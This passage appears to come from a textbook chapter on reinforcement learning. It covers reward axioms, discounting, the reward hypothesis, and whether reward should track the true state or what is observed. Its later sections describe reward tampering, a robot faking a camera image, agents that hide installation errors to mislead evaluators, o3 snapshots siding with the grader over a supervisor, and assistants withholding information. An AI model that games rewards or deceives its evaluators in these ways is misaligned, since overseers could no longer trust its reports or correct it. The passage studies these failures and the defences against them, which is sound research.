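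When the multiplier varies, two options that are each preferred separately can be worth less together than the two alternatives. Suppose a diner chooses a starter and then a main course, and the starter's multiplier scales the value of the main course. A spicy starter has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5, because it dulls the palate, and a mild starter has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. The better main course is worth 10 and the other 9. The diner prefers the spicy starter on its own, and prefers the better main course after either starter. But the spicy starter with the better main course is worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, while the mild starter with the worse main course is worth 1 + 9 = 10.

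Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rule out such cases with a stronger axiom, additivity. Suppose an agent compares two gambles, and each has a branch that begins with the same sequence of events. Additivity requires the agent's preference to stay the same if we replace that sequence in both gambles with any other that ends in the same state. Unlike memorylessness, additivity applies even when the gambles' other branches differ.

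To see why this forces m(t) = 1, take a coin toss that gives some sequence τ on heads and nothing on tails. The agent is indifferent between this toss and one that gives nothing on heads and τ on tails. Now put the transition t at the start of the heads branch in both. By additivity the agent is still indifferent, so an even chance of t·τ or nothing is as good as an even chance of t or τ. In terms of utility,

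r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ),

and m(t) must be 1 whenever u(τ) is not 0.

The result is a plain sum with no discounting because the axiom lets a longer opening replace a shorter one. In the proof, t delays τ by a step, and the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent to the delay. If the axiom allowed swaps only between openings of equal length, and any transition could follow any other, the same kind of argument would make all the multipliers equal to a constant γ, which need not be 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh instead recover γ by letting the process end with probability 1 − γ after each step, so that a reward k steps away arrives with probability γ^k.

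Some agents care only about the final state, as in chess but not in gymnastics. Their utility is the final state's score minus the starting state's score. A patient who cares only about her final health fits this form. Her reward each week is the change in her health score, and the rewards add up without discounting.

### A cliff walk that no fixed discount factor fits

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example of apparently reasonable preferences that need variable multipliers. A walker travels along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. The walker can drop down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

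Pitis also assigns utilities to plans that involve dropping down. For the last column, we model the walk with three states, one for each path, and a fixed γ of 0.9, and choose the rewards to match as many plans as possible.

| Plan | Assigned utility | Value with γ fixed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| Start on the middle path and drop at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start on the middle path and drop after one step | 70 | 70 |
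| Start on the high path and drop twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the high path and drop twice after one step | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | −20 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 | −30 |

The model matches the first five plans but puts the last two in the wrong order. No other γ below 1 would correct the order. Delaying the drop from the middle path by one step changes the utility from 80 to 70, so the reward for a step on the middle path must be 70 − 80γ. The same delay on the high path changes the utility from 70 to 60, so the reward there must be 60 − 70γ. The middle reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so the model's utility for staying on the middle path forever is 10 higher than for staying on the high path forever, whatever γ is, although the assigned utility is 50 lower.

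Variable multipliers fit all seven plans. In one solution, a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5, and a step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875. All other steps have a multiplier of 0.9. Staying on the high path is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, as it should be.

Pitis argues that these preferences are not irrational. They satisfy versions of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and three further conditions. The agent must be indifferent between policies that lead to identical behaviour, its preference between later plans must be the same before and after it takes an action, and steps in the distant future must eventually stop mattering. From these seven conditions he derives the same form as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, a reward plus a multiplier times the utility of what follows.

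Pitis even allows some multipliers above 1. Epstein's argument excludes them because repeating such a step forever could make utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that endless repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player can't keep repeating the same opening move. Suppose a walker who tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time, and then drops to the low path. Even with a multiplier of 1.2 for each step on the high path, trying to stay there has a finite utility of 182.5, because the walker is certain to slip eventually.

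A fixed γ can still give the right best policy. For any γ below 1, Pitis sets the reward for an action to

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ E[U\*(s′)].

U\*(s, a) is the utility of taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards, and U\*(s′) is the best attainable utility from the next state. Adding γE[U\*(s′)] back to the reward gives U\*(s, a), so the best policy and its utility are the same in the new model as before. This formula gives the rewards behind the table's last column. It works for every γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, so we cannot infer an agent's discount factor from its best behaviour alone.

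The errors affect an agent that must choose among imperfect plans. Suppose a walker on the high path can either stay there forever or drop one level and stay on the middle path. Under the variable multipliers, staying is worth 50 and dropping is worth −2. In the fixed-γ model, staying is worth −30 and dropping is worth −20, so the walker would drop. Complex problems usually force agents to settle for imperfect plans, so a model that is right only about the best plan may lead them to choose badly.

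### Preferences over what the agent sees and does

Preferences over sequences of states are awkward in a POMDP because the agent doesn't see the states. Bowling and colleagues instead start from preferences over histories of observations and actions, which require no model of the hidden state. The history can be the agent's own or that of a designer, who may observe more than the agent does.

To the four standard axioms they add temporal γ-indifference, which is easiest to understand with γ = 1. Imagine an hour in a waiting room, followed by either a holiday or a day at work. Compare these two coin tosses:

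- Heads gives the waiting room and then the holiday, and tails gives the day at work.
- Heads gives the waiting room and then the day at work, and tails gives the holiday.

Both tosses give the same chances of the waiting room, the holiday and the day at work. They differ only in whether the wait would delay the holiday or the day at work. With γ = 1, the axiom requires indifference between the tosses, however much better the holiday is.

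An impatient person would rather delay the day at work, and a γ below 1 allows for this by changing the odds. For any histories or gambles A and B, and any step t, the axiom requires indifference between these two gambles:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), or B with probability γ/(1 + γ)
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), or A with probability γ/(1 + γ)

Suppose the holiday is worth 10, the day at work 0 and the hour of waiting −1, with γ = 0.9. The delayed holiday is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the delayed day at work is worth −1. At even odds, a gamble between the delayed holiday and the immediate day at work has an expected utility of 4, while a gamble between the immediate holiday and the delayed day at work has an expected utility of 4.5. If the delayed outcome in each gamble has a probability of 10/19 instead, both gambles have an expected utility of 80/19,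 or about 4.21. The axiom therefore requires a delay to shrink the difference in value between any two futures by the same factor γ.

The factor may depend on the step t, provided that it stays between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if a Markov reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) exist with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every history h. To derive the formula from the axioms, take A to be h and B to be the empty history, which has a utility of 0. Multiplying the resulting equation by 1 + γ(t) gives the formula directly.

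Memorylessness gives the same form, but also allows factors above 1. If γ(t) = 1 for every t, the new axiom is equivalent to additivity. The standard POMDP objective requires the same γ at every step, which neither the five axioms nor memorylessness guarantees.

The theorem also suggests a way to measure γ. If one good week has a utility of 6 and two good weeks have a utility of 11.4, the second week contributes 5.4, so γ for a good week is 5.4/6 = 0.9. Repeating the comparison for a bad week would show whether the same discount factor applies. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers every reward and discount factor this way, using only comparisons of single steps, the same steps repeated once, and gambles among them.

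A discount factor that varies can complicate planning when the state is hidden. With a constant γ, the belief is enough to choose a plan. It is also enough if the factor depends only on observations and actions, because the agent knows its own history. But if the factor depends on the hidden state, the agent has to weight the probability of each state by the factors accumulated along the possible paths to it, and two histories with the same belief may require different plans.

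### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on the reward hypothesis, a well-known claim in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. The hypothesis holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* traces the claim to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004.

The hypothesis holds for some goals but not others. If a goal is a preference over histories and the reward must be Markov, the hypothesis holds exactly when the preference satisfies the five axioms of Bowling and colleagues. Comparing policies requires a further rule because they may run forever. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some length onward, the histories it produces are at least as good as the other's. This rule lets the theorem cover average reward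 as well as discounted reward.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the five conditions and notes that much of the connection between rewards and preferences comes from the Markov property. It also treats the range of goals that rewards can express as only one question about them, since much of their appeal has been computational. The debate continued after the theorem, even among the four people who proved it. One of them, Abel, later co-wrote *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), which lists the reward hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas.

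Some ordinary goals violate the continuity axiom. For example, a doctor may put survival before comfort and consider comfort only to break ties. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop this axiom and obtain rewards made of several numbers in order of priority. They identify a condition under which one number cannot represent the preferences and two are needed. Optimal policies under these ordered rewards keep many of the useful properties of optimal policies under single-number rewards.

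A limit on average harm can violate independence. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, a strong drug scores 1 for comfort and −1 for safety, and a mild drug scores 0 for comfort and 1 for safety. The doctor wants as much comfort as possible, provided that average safety is not negative. She prefers an even chance of either drug to the strong drug for certain, because only the gamble satisfies the limit. Now suppose a fair coin is tossed first. If it lands heads, the patient gets the mild drug, and if it lands tails, the patient gets whichever option the doctor chose. Choosing the strong drug now yields an average comfort of 0.5 and an average safety of 0, while choosing the gamble yields 0.25 and 0.5. Both satisfy the limit, so her preference reverses and she chooses the strong drug. The best treatment after tails therefore depends on what the patient would have received after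 heads.

A penalty for variance also makes past rewards affect later choices. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive either 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues trace this to temporal γ-indifference and propose adding the earlier reward to the state. That can reproduce the agent's best policy but not its full ranking of gambles. A certain total of x has no variance, so its score is x. Expected utility would then have to rank gambles by their average total, with no penalty for variance.

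People's choices also violate the axioms in many experiments. Bowling and colleagues respond that a goal is separate from how someone pursues it, so a person with a consistent goal may still pursue it badly. This defends the theorem but doesn't show that people's goals are consistent.

### Ranking policies and enlarging the state

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if the goal is a single policy that picks a definite action in each state, a reward of 1 for following it and −1 for departing from it is always enough to express the goal. Expressing a goal is harder if the reward must also rank the other policies, or make several policies best and exclude the rest.

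*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel and colleagues, 2021) showed that Markov rewards cannot express some preferences. Bowling and colleagues discuss two kinds of counterexample. In one, the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one just in what it does in a state that neither ever reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so every reward function gives them the same value. This objection is weak for anyone who cares only about what happens, and Bowling and colleagues exclude by assumption any preference between policies with identical histories.

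In the other kind, whether an action is acceptable depends on what the agent does elsewhere. Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall, and its owner wants it to mop either room and vacuum the other. If both ways of doing this are best policies, then mopping is a best action in the kitchen and also in the hall. Mopping both rooms must then be a best policy too, which is not what she wants.

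The usual reply is to enlarge the state. If the robot's state includes how it cleaned the previous room, a Markov reward can favour switching methods. With two rooms and two methods, this takes only four states, but other goals require much more memory. Pitis describes a general construction that treats two histories as the same state only if they end in the same original state and leave the agent with the same preferences over future policies. He warns that the number of new states may be uncountable even if the original number was finite.

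Enlarging the state can also restore a constant γ. In the cliff example, the state could include the product of all the multipliers so far, and each reward could be multiplied by that product and divided by γ^t. The discounted sum would then give every plan its correct utility. Bowling and colleagues suggest something similar, where the designer gives the agent rewards that already include the discount. Both approaches require tracking a number that depends on the past, and both can give identical steps different rewards.

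In a POMDP, the difficulty of adding information to the state also depends on whether the agent can observe that information. The cleaning robot knows what it did in the last room, so it can store that exactly. If the reward depended on how dirty the last room was, the robot would need a belief about the past as well as the present, and the larger hidden state would make planning harder.

If the state may contain the whole history, any preference that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has a suitable reward, namely the change in utility at each step. The reward hypothesis therefore adds to expected utility theory only if the state's contents are restricted in some way.

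### When choosing has a value of its own

Many learning methods encourage exploration by adding a bonus proportional to the entropy of the agent's policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. The bonus conflicts with independence, under which a random choice between actions is worth only the average of their values. If two actions are each worth 10, a coin toss between them should also be worth 10, but a bonus with a weight of 1 raises its value to 10 + ln 2, or about 10.69.

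Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by applying independence only to chance events in the world. Different axioms govern the agent's own choices. The relative probability of two actions may depend only on the difference between their values, and an action's probability may depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable. Better actions must also be more likely, and improving an option must never make the agent worse off. With at least three actions, these conditions imply that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is its value and β is a positive number that controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. The value of having the choice is

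V = (1/β) ln Σ e^(βQ),

which equals the average value of the actions plus 1/β times the entropy.

The agent still has a reward and a multiplier for each step, but its total utility is no longer an expected sum of rewards for what happens, because it also values having a choice. Two situations with the same probabilities of the same events can therefore differ in value. Designers can choose whether to build an agent with such preferences, and ordinary expected reward remains the right objective for someone who cares only about the events.

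Pitis acknowledges that the condition linking probabilities to lost value is strong and that the proof relies heavily on it. The axioms also give odd results when options are near copies of each other. His example is a language model with eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases. Together, the paraphrases get about 91% of the probability under the formula. If each reply is worth 10 and β = 1, the choice has a value of 12.40, compared with 10.69 if the ten paraphrases counted as one reply.

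## Should reward depend on what is true or on what is seen?

So far the doctor's reward has depended on the patient's actual health, which the doctor never observes directly. A modeller could instead make it depend on the signals the doctor sees, such as the patient's temperature or how well the patient says they feel. This choice can change which action is best, even for an agent that plans perfectly and knows the true state.

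Suppose a room gets dirty every night. Each morning a robot can try to clean it, which reduces its reward by 3 and works nine times out of ten. A camera points at the room, and the robot can permanently tape a photograph of the clean room over the lens, which reduces its reward by 1 once. The owner can reward the robot with 10 for each day the room is clean, or for each day the camera shows a clean room. The discount factor γ is 0.9 per day.

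| Plan | Value if the owner pays for a clean room | Value if the owner pays for a clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean every day | 60 | 60 |
| Tape up the photograph and never clean | −1 | 99 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Cleaning earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 a day under either scheme, for a discounted total of 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. Taping up the photograph earns 10 a day forever if reward depends on what the camera sees, and nothing if it depends on the actual state of the room. A robot that tapes it up knows that the room is dirty, and better sensors or planning would not change its choice.

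A POMDP can use either kind of reward. We can convert a reward r(o) for an observation into a reward for a state and action by averaging r(o) over the observations that may follow, provided that the state records whether the photograph is up. Belief updates and planning then work as before. The practical difference is who supplies the reward. If a designer writes down R(s, a) in advance, the agent can estimate its reward from its belief, and nobody has to observe the room. If the agent instead learns from rewards as they arrive, a person or device has to produce them using only measurements.

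### Whose observations count

Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective if the histories in their representation theorem are the agent's own, so the agent either observes the reward or can compute it from its observations. They call a goal objective if the histories are those of a designer, who sends the agent a reward as a separate signal and whose observations may include the agent's actions. The same axioms yield a Markov reward in both cases, but for an objective goal the reward depends on the designer's latest observation.

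A goal can be objective in this sense and still not depend on what is true. An owner who walks through the room every evening can reward a clean room, but one who has only the camera feed receives the same history from a clean room as from the photograph. Even if she cares about the room itself, no preference over her histories can distinguish the two. Seeing the robot's actions too would help, because taping up a photograph is one of them.

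### Raising the reward without doing the task

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which tracks the task the designer wants done, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. In a textbook MDP, an action can raise later rewards only by changing the state. In practice, a program computes the reward from sensor data, and both the program and the sensors are part of the world, so an action can also raise the observed reward by changing the program or its input.

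Their example of the first kind is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the program. Two other squares let the agent change the program. An agent that maximises observed reward changes the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then pushes both into the goal area.

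One remedy is to have the agent judge all future states by the reward program in force now. If Θ_t is the program at step t and k is the present step, the objective changes from Σ R(S_t; Θ_t) to Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), so the agent no longer gains directly from rewriting the program. But if the agent expects its later self to follow the program in force then, it has a reason to protect the present one. On the grid, it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. If the agent instead plans as though the present program will govern all its future actions, it has no such reason. It then neither seeks nor avoids the user's correction, and ends up gathering diamonds.

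Tampering with the input corresponds to the photograph over the lens. In a second version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera, and it gets the most reward by covering the whole view and going to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues note that this behavior is partly restrained, because an agent that covers its only camera also blinds itself, which may leave it worse off later. The cleaning robot faces no such restraint if the owner's camera is separate from its own.

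Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward be computed from the agent's belief about the state. The standard POMDP objective already does something close to this. The robot that tapes up the photograph still believes that the room is dirty, so it earns nothing. This remedy has three requirements. First, the reward program must read the belief correctly, which is easy when the belief is a table of probabilities but hard when it is stored in a neural network's memory. Second, the agent must have no reason to distort the model that produces its beliefs. Third, the agent's observations must at least sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

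The analysis traces causal paths from actions to rewards. If no path runs through the reward program, the agent has no incentive to tamper with it. The analysis can't establish that an incentive exists, because tampering may or may not increase reward even when there is such a path. It also doesn't show whether the reward describes the task well.

### When the judge sees only part

For many tasks nobody can write a reward program, and designers use human judgments instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of behaviours, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the agent learns to maximise that reward. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what this process teaches an agent when the evaluator sees only part of what it did. They assume the following:

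- The agent sees the full state. The evaluator sees only observations, and a given state always produces the same one.
- The evaluator forms a belief about the whole sequence of states from the observations.
- She compares two behaviours by their expected discounted returns under that belief, and picks the better-looking one more reliably as the gap grows.
- The training program treats her choices as judgments of the actual states, and has an unlimited number of them.

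The third assumption is generous to the evaluator, and whether people judge by summed reward at all is a separate question. Under these assumptions, training favours the policy that maximises

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻,

where J is the policy's true value, E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates its discounted return, and E⁻ is the average amount by which she underestimates it.

Suppose that training picks a policy that is truly worse than the best one but looks better. Its J is lower and its J_obs is higher, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must also be higher. The evaluator therefore overestimates it more than she would the best policy, underestimates it less, or does both. Lang and colleagues, who proved this result, call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues,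 2026) expresses the result as an inequality, in which the worse policy must gain at least as much from evaluation error, relative to the best policy, as it loses in true value. In the cleaning example, the photograph gains 100 from evaluation error and loses 61 in true value.

The proof is little more than arithmetic, and "deceptive" here implies nothing about the agent's intentions. The theorem doesn't establish how often the true and apparent best policies differ. If the evaluator knew the policy and the environment exactly and reasoned perfectly, her errors would average to zero and J_obs would equal J, even if she observed nothing.

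### Hiding a failure and proving a point

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, which needs the driver. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent can install CUDA normally, so that any error appears in the log, or suppress the error messages. With γ = 1, the return is 1 for the driver alone, 11 if both installations work, −4 if CUDA fails and the error is logged, and −5 if CUDA fails and the error is hidden.

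If the log contains nothing about the second installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after installing the driver or hid a failure. Given such a log, she assigns a hidden failure a probability of 0.5 in the first case below, where the installation works half the time, and 0.9 in the second, where it works one time in ten.

| Plan after installing the driver | True value, case 1 | Apparent value, case 1 | True value, case 2 | Apparent value, case 2 |
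|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case the agent should install normally, but training favours hiding errors. A hidden failure has a return of −5, yet the evaluator values the silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Hiding errors looks better to her than logging them unless the probability she assigns to a hidden failure exceeds 5/6.

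In the second case her suspicion is high enough to deter the agent from hiding errors, but it also counts against an agent that sensibly stops. Training therefore favours an open attempt that fails nine times in ten, only because she can then see from the log that the agent is hiding nothing. Telling evaluators to be more sceptical is not a general solution, because the suspicion that deters hiding also discourages sensible stopping.

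### When feedback still reveals the true return

The training program could do better if its inputs included what the evaluator sees and believes. It could then use her choices to calculate the difference in expected discounted return between any two logs, where each expectation averages over the state sequences that she thinks may have produced the log. Those averages may or may not determine the discounted return of each sequence.

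Let B be the matrix of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each log and a column for each state sequence, and let Γ turn a reward for each state into a discounted return for each sequence. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback determines the discounted return, up to a constant, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

The first set, ker B, contains every change to the discounted returns that averages to zero under each of her beliefs, so it doesn't affect her choices. The second, im Γ, contains every change that some reward on states could produce. If zero is the only change in both sets, no other reward function explains her choices equally well.

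The assumption that value adds up over steps can therefore make up for missing observations. In a second example, an agent installs the programming language Python and then perhaps NumPy, a Python package. NumPy installs silently, so the log is the same whether it succeeded or the agent never tried, but other logs are unambiguous. Comparing a failed attempt at the start with doing nothing shows how much a failure lowers the return. Adding that amount back to the return for "Python installed, NumPy failed" gives the return for Python alone. The silent log is a known mixture of Python alone and Python with NumPy, so its apparent return then determines the return for Python with NumPy. Without additivity, the effect of a failure at the start could not be used to infer its effect after Python was installed.

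In the CUDA example, the program can't recover the true return. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the program can learn only the average return of the two kinds of success from feedback. A reward function can fit every choice the evaluator makes while giving an enormous bonus to success with errors suppressed and a matching penalty to ordinary success, and an agent trained on it would learn to hide its errors.

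Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of these examples, using a simulated evaluator and giving the training program her exact beliefs. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that took her beliefs into account found it in three of the four. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback had not ruled out bad reward functions. Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return if the condition above holds. If it fails, a reward function that fits the feedback perfectly can lead to a worse policy than ordinary training would.

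### Modelling what evaluators believe

No real evaluator has a probability for every possible sequence of states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with beliefs about features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. This example comes from a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. Their approval taught the robot to put its hand in front of the ball. A program given the evaluators' beliefs could credit their approval to grasping instead.

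In this model, a behaviour's true return is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator likes it. The ordinary discounted return is a special case in which each feature is the discounted number of times a particular transition occurs. When the evaluator gives feedback, she applies the same preferences to the features she believes are present. A program can recover the true return if every behaviour's real features are a weighted combination of the sets of features she believes are present on different occasions. If she never believes that the hand is merely in front of the ball, for example, the program can't learn from her feedback how much she likes that outcome. A second camera angle might lead her to form that belief.

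The program can use a richer list of features than the evaluator's if a linear translation turns it into hers in a way that matches her beliefs, and if the feedback still determines the return. Lang and Forré propose, but do not test, taking such a list from the internal representations of a large AI model.

Evaluators also have beliefs about what the agent will do next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Preferring the cliff road makes sense only if the trained car will drive well enough to stay on it. In a simplified setting with noiseless comparisons of single steps, they prove that an error of δ in the evaluator's estimate of an action's value lowers the trained policy's value by at most δ/(1 − γ). This bound is 10δ when γ is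 0.9 and 100δ when it is 0.99, so the guarantee weakens as the agent gives more weight to the future.

In one simulation, an agent crossed a grid with cliffs and sometimes moved at random. When half its moves were random, an evaluator who knew this produced a policy with an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for one who assumed perfect control. But when a tenth of the moves were random, the evaluator who assumed perfect control did better, with 3.11 against 1.47, so accurate beliefs were not always best.

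In a study with 46 people in each group, those who first saw a video of a car crashing chose cautious driving more often than those who first saw one of a car driving well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video, and the analysis included only very confident answers. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour, because a flattering selection would also bias their judgments.

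### Do trained models follow the grader?

When the grader's judgment and the designer's aim agree, an agent that pursues one behaves the same as an agent that pursues the other. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these agents by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

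The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. On 14 coding tests, later snapshots also tended to side with the grader over users or developers more than earlier ones did, although the strength of the trend varied. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

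This is good evidence that more training on rewards can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it thinks the grader wants. The experiment did not vary what the grader could see, so it tests the motive behind deceptive inflation rather than the theorem. Because the run left out safety training, the figures don't apply to the public version of o3.

### Giving evaluators more information

If the problem is what the evaluator can't see, an obvious remedy is to show her more. Li and colleagues add a second model, a monitor, that reads the agent's full record of actions and results and looks for deception. A third model, the verifier, checks the monitor's claims against the record, and each claim it confirms reduces the agent's reward. Confirmed claims also increase the monitor's reward, which gives it an incentive to keep detecting deception as the agent changes its methods.

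The penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains from misleading the evaluator. In the cleaning example, the photograph has an apparent value of 99 and cleaning has a value of 60, so an expected discounted penalty above 39 would make the photograph worse than cleaning. Li and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty leads to honest behaviour at equilibrium, even if the verifier makes mistakes, as long as it still scores a correct report above an incorrect one.

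In tests on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative. It also did better at completing tasks without deception, by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent.

These results strongly support evaluating the whole record where one exists, but a full record doesn't guarantee a correct judgment. Lang and Forré point out that a person can read every line of an attempted mathematical proof and still not know whether it is right. The monitor also can't report what the record leaves out, such as whether the robot's cleaning fluid is damaging the floor.

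### Keeping the agent unsure of the reward

Another reply is to treat the intended reward as part of the hidden state. The agent uses the user's instructions and corrections as evidence about what she wants. It then acts to maximise the intended reward it expects under its belief, without ever receiving a reward. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent's only reason to influence this evidence is to make it more informative. On the grid with rocks and diamonds, the agent goes straight to the user to find out what to collect.

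The agent might interrogate the user to get more informative evidence, so such evidence is not always welcome. The method also depends heavily on the designer's assumptions about how the user's behaviour reflects her wishes. The agent can't fix these assumptions from experience because it never observes the intended reward. If the assumptions are wrong, it may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

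Even an assistant that fully shares a human's goal may have reason to hide things from her. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study a human and an assistant who maximise the same expected discounted reward, though only the human knows what the reward is. Each may see things the other doesn't. The researchers ask whether the assistant would ever choose an action that gives the human less information over an otherwise identical one that gives her more.

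The assistant would sometimes hide information from her, because it learns what she likes from her choices. Suppose a traveller can take a train or a bus, and today the bus is running late. If she knows this, she takes the train whatever her usual taste, and the assistant learns nothing. If it hides the delay, her choice shows which she prefers, and that may improve many later trips. A γ close to 1 makes hiding the delay more attractive, just as it does listening in the tiger problem. The incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant which she prefers, or if she chooses with its need to learn in mind.

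Emmons and colleagues find two other reasons to hide information. First, an assistant with no other way to send a message can signal by hiding information, for example by switching off the display for a machine it knows is faulty. The human may learn more from the blank display than she loses. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not reduce her information. Second, if she makes more mistakes with full information than with part of it, the assistant can improve her choice by leaving something out.

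## Why is future reward discounted at all?

Modellers may discount future reward by a factor γ because they need the sum to stay finite, expect the process to end at some point, have only limited data to learn from, or prefer reward to come sooner. All four reasons lead to the same formula, so a reader who sees γ = 0.99 can't tell which one a system's designers had in mind. But the appropriate value of γ depends on the reason, and only the preference for earlier reward is a claim about what is worth having and when.

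### Keeping the sum finite

If no reward is larger than R in size, the discounted return can't exceed R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ).

The same sum limits the error from ignoring the distant future. The rewards from step H onward add or subtract at most γ^H × R/(1 − γ). With R = 6, the doctor's reward for a week in good health, the limits are:

| γ | Largest possible return | Most that can follow the first 50 steps | Most that can follow the first 500 steps | Steps until the limit is 1% of the largest return |
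|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 0.31 | Practically 0 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 363 | 3.9 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 6,000 | 5,707 | 3,638 | 4,603 |

With γ at 0.9 per week, the doctor can plan for a year and ignore later rewards, but with γ at 0.999, more than half of the possible value may come after the first nine and a half years.

Discounting also makes the standard calculation of values converge. The calculation starts with any guess at the value of each belief and repeatedly revises it with the Bellman equation. If two guesses differ by at most d at every belief, each action's scores under them differ by at most γd, because the immediate rewards are the same and the later values are multiplied by γ. The highest scores then also differ by at most γd. An update that shrinks every gap in this way is called a contraction. The update leaves the true value function unchanged, so each round multiplies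 the guess's largest error by γ or less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the contraction and the finite sum as the mathematical advantages of discounting.

For a patient who is permanently well, the true value at γ = 0.9 is 60. Starting from a guess of 0, the first three rounds give 6, 11.4 and 16.26, so the error shrinks by a tenth each round. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts this geometric rate with the slower guarantees for methods that learn from sampled experience. A standard bound, which Yu and Bertsekas use in *Discretized Approximations for POMDP with Average Cost*, shows when to stop. If a round changes the guess by at most δ, the remaining error is at most δ/(1 − γ). After a change of 0.01, the error is at most 0.1 when γ is 0.9, but could be as large as 10 when γ is 0.999.

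Any γ below 1 gives these guarantees, and a lower one gives faster convergence. A process with a fixed number of steps doesn't need a γ below 1, because its total reward is finite without discounting.

### A chance that the process ends

Suppose that nobody discounts anything, but that after each step the process ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever has happened so far. The agent collects the reward at step t only if the process has survived t of these chances, which has probability γ^t. The expected undiscounted total is therefore

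E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

which is the usual objective. This is how Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recovered γ.

Step 0 of the process always happens, step 1 happens with probability γ, step 2 with probability γ², and so on, so the expected number of steps is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). That is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. People often call this number the effective horizon, but rewards beyond it still count. With γ = 0.99, the steps after the first hundred have 37% of the total weight.

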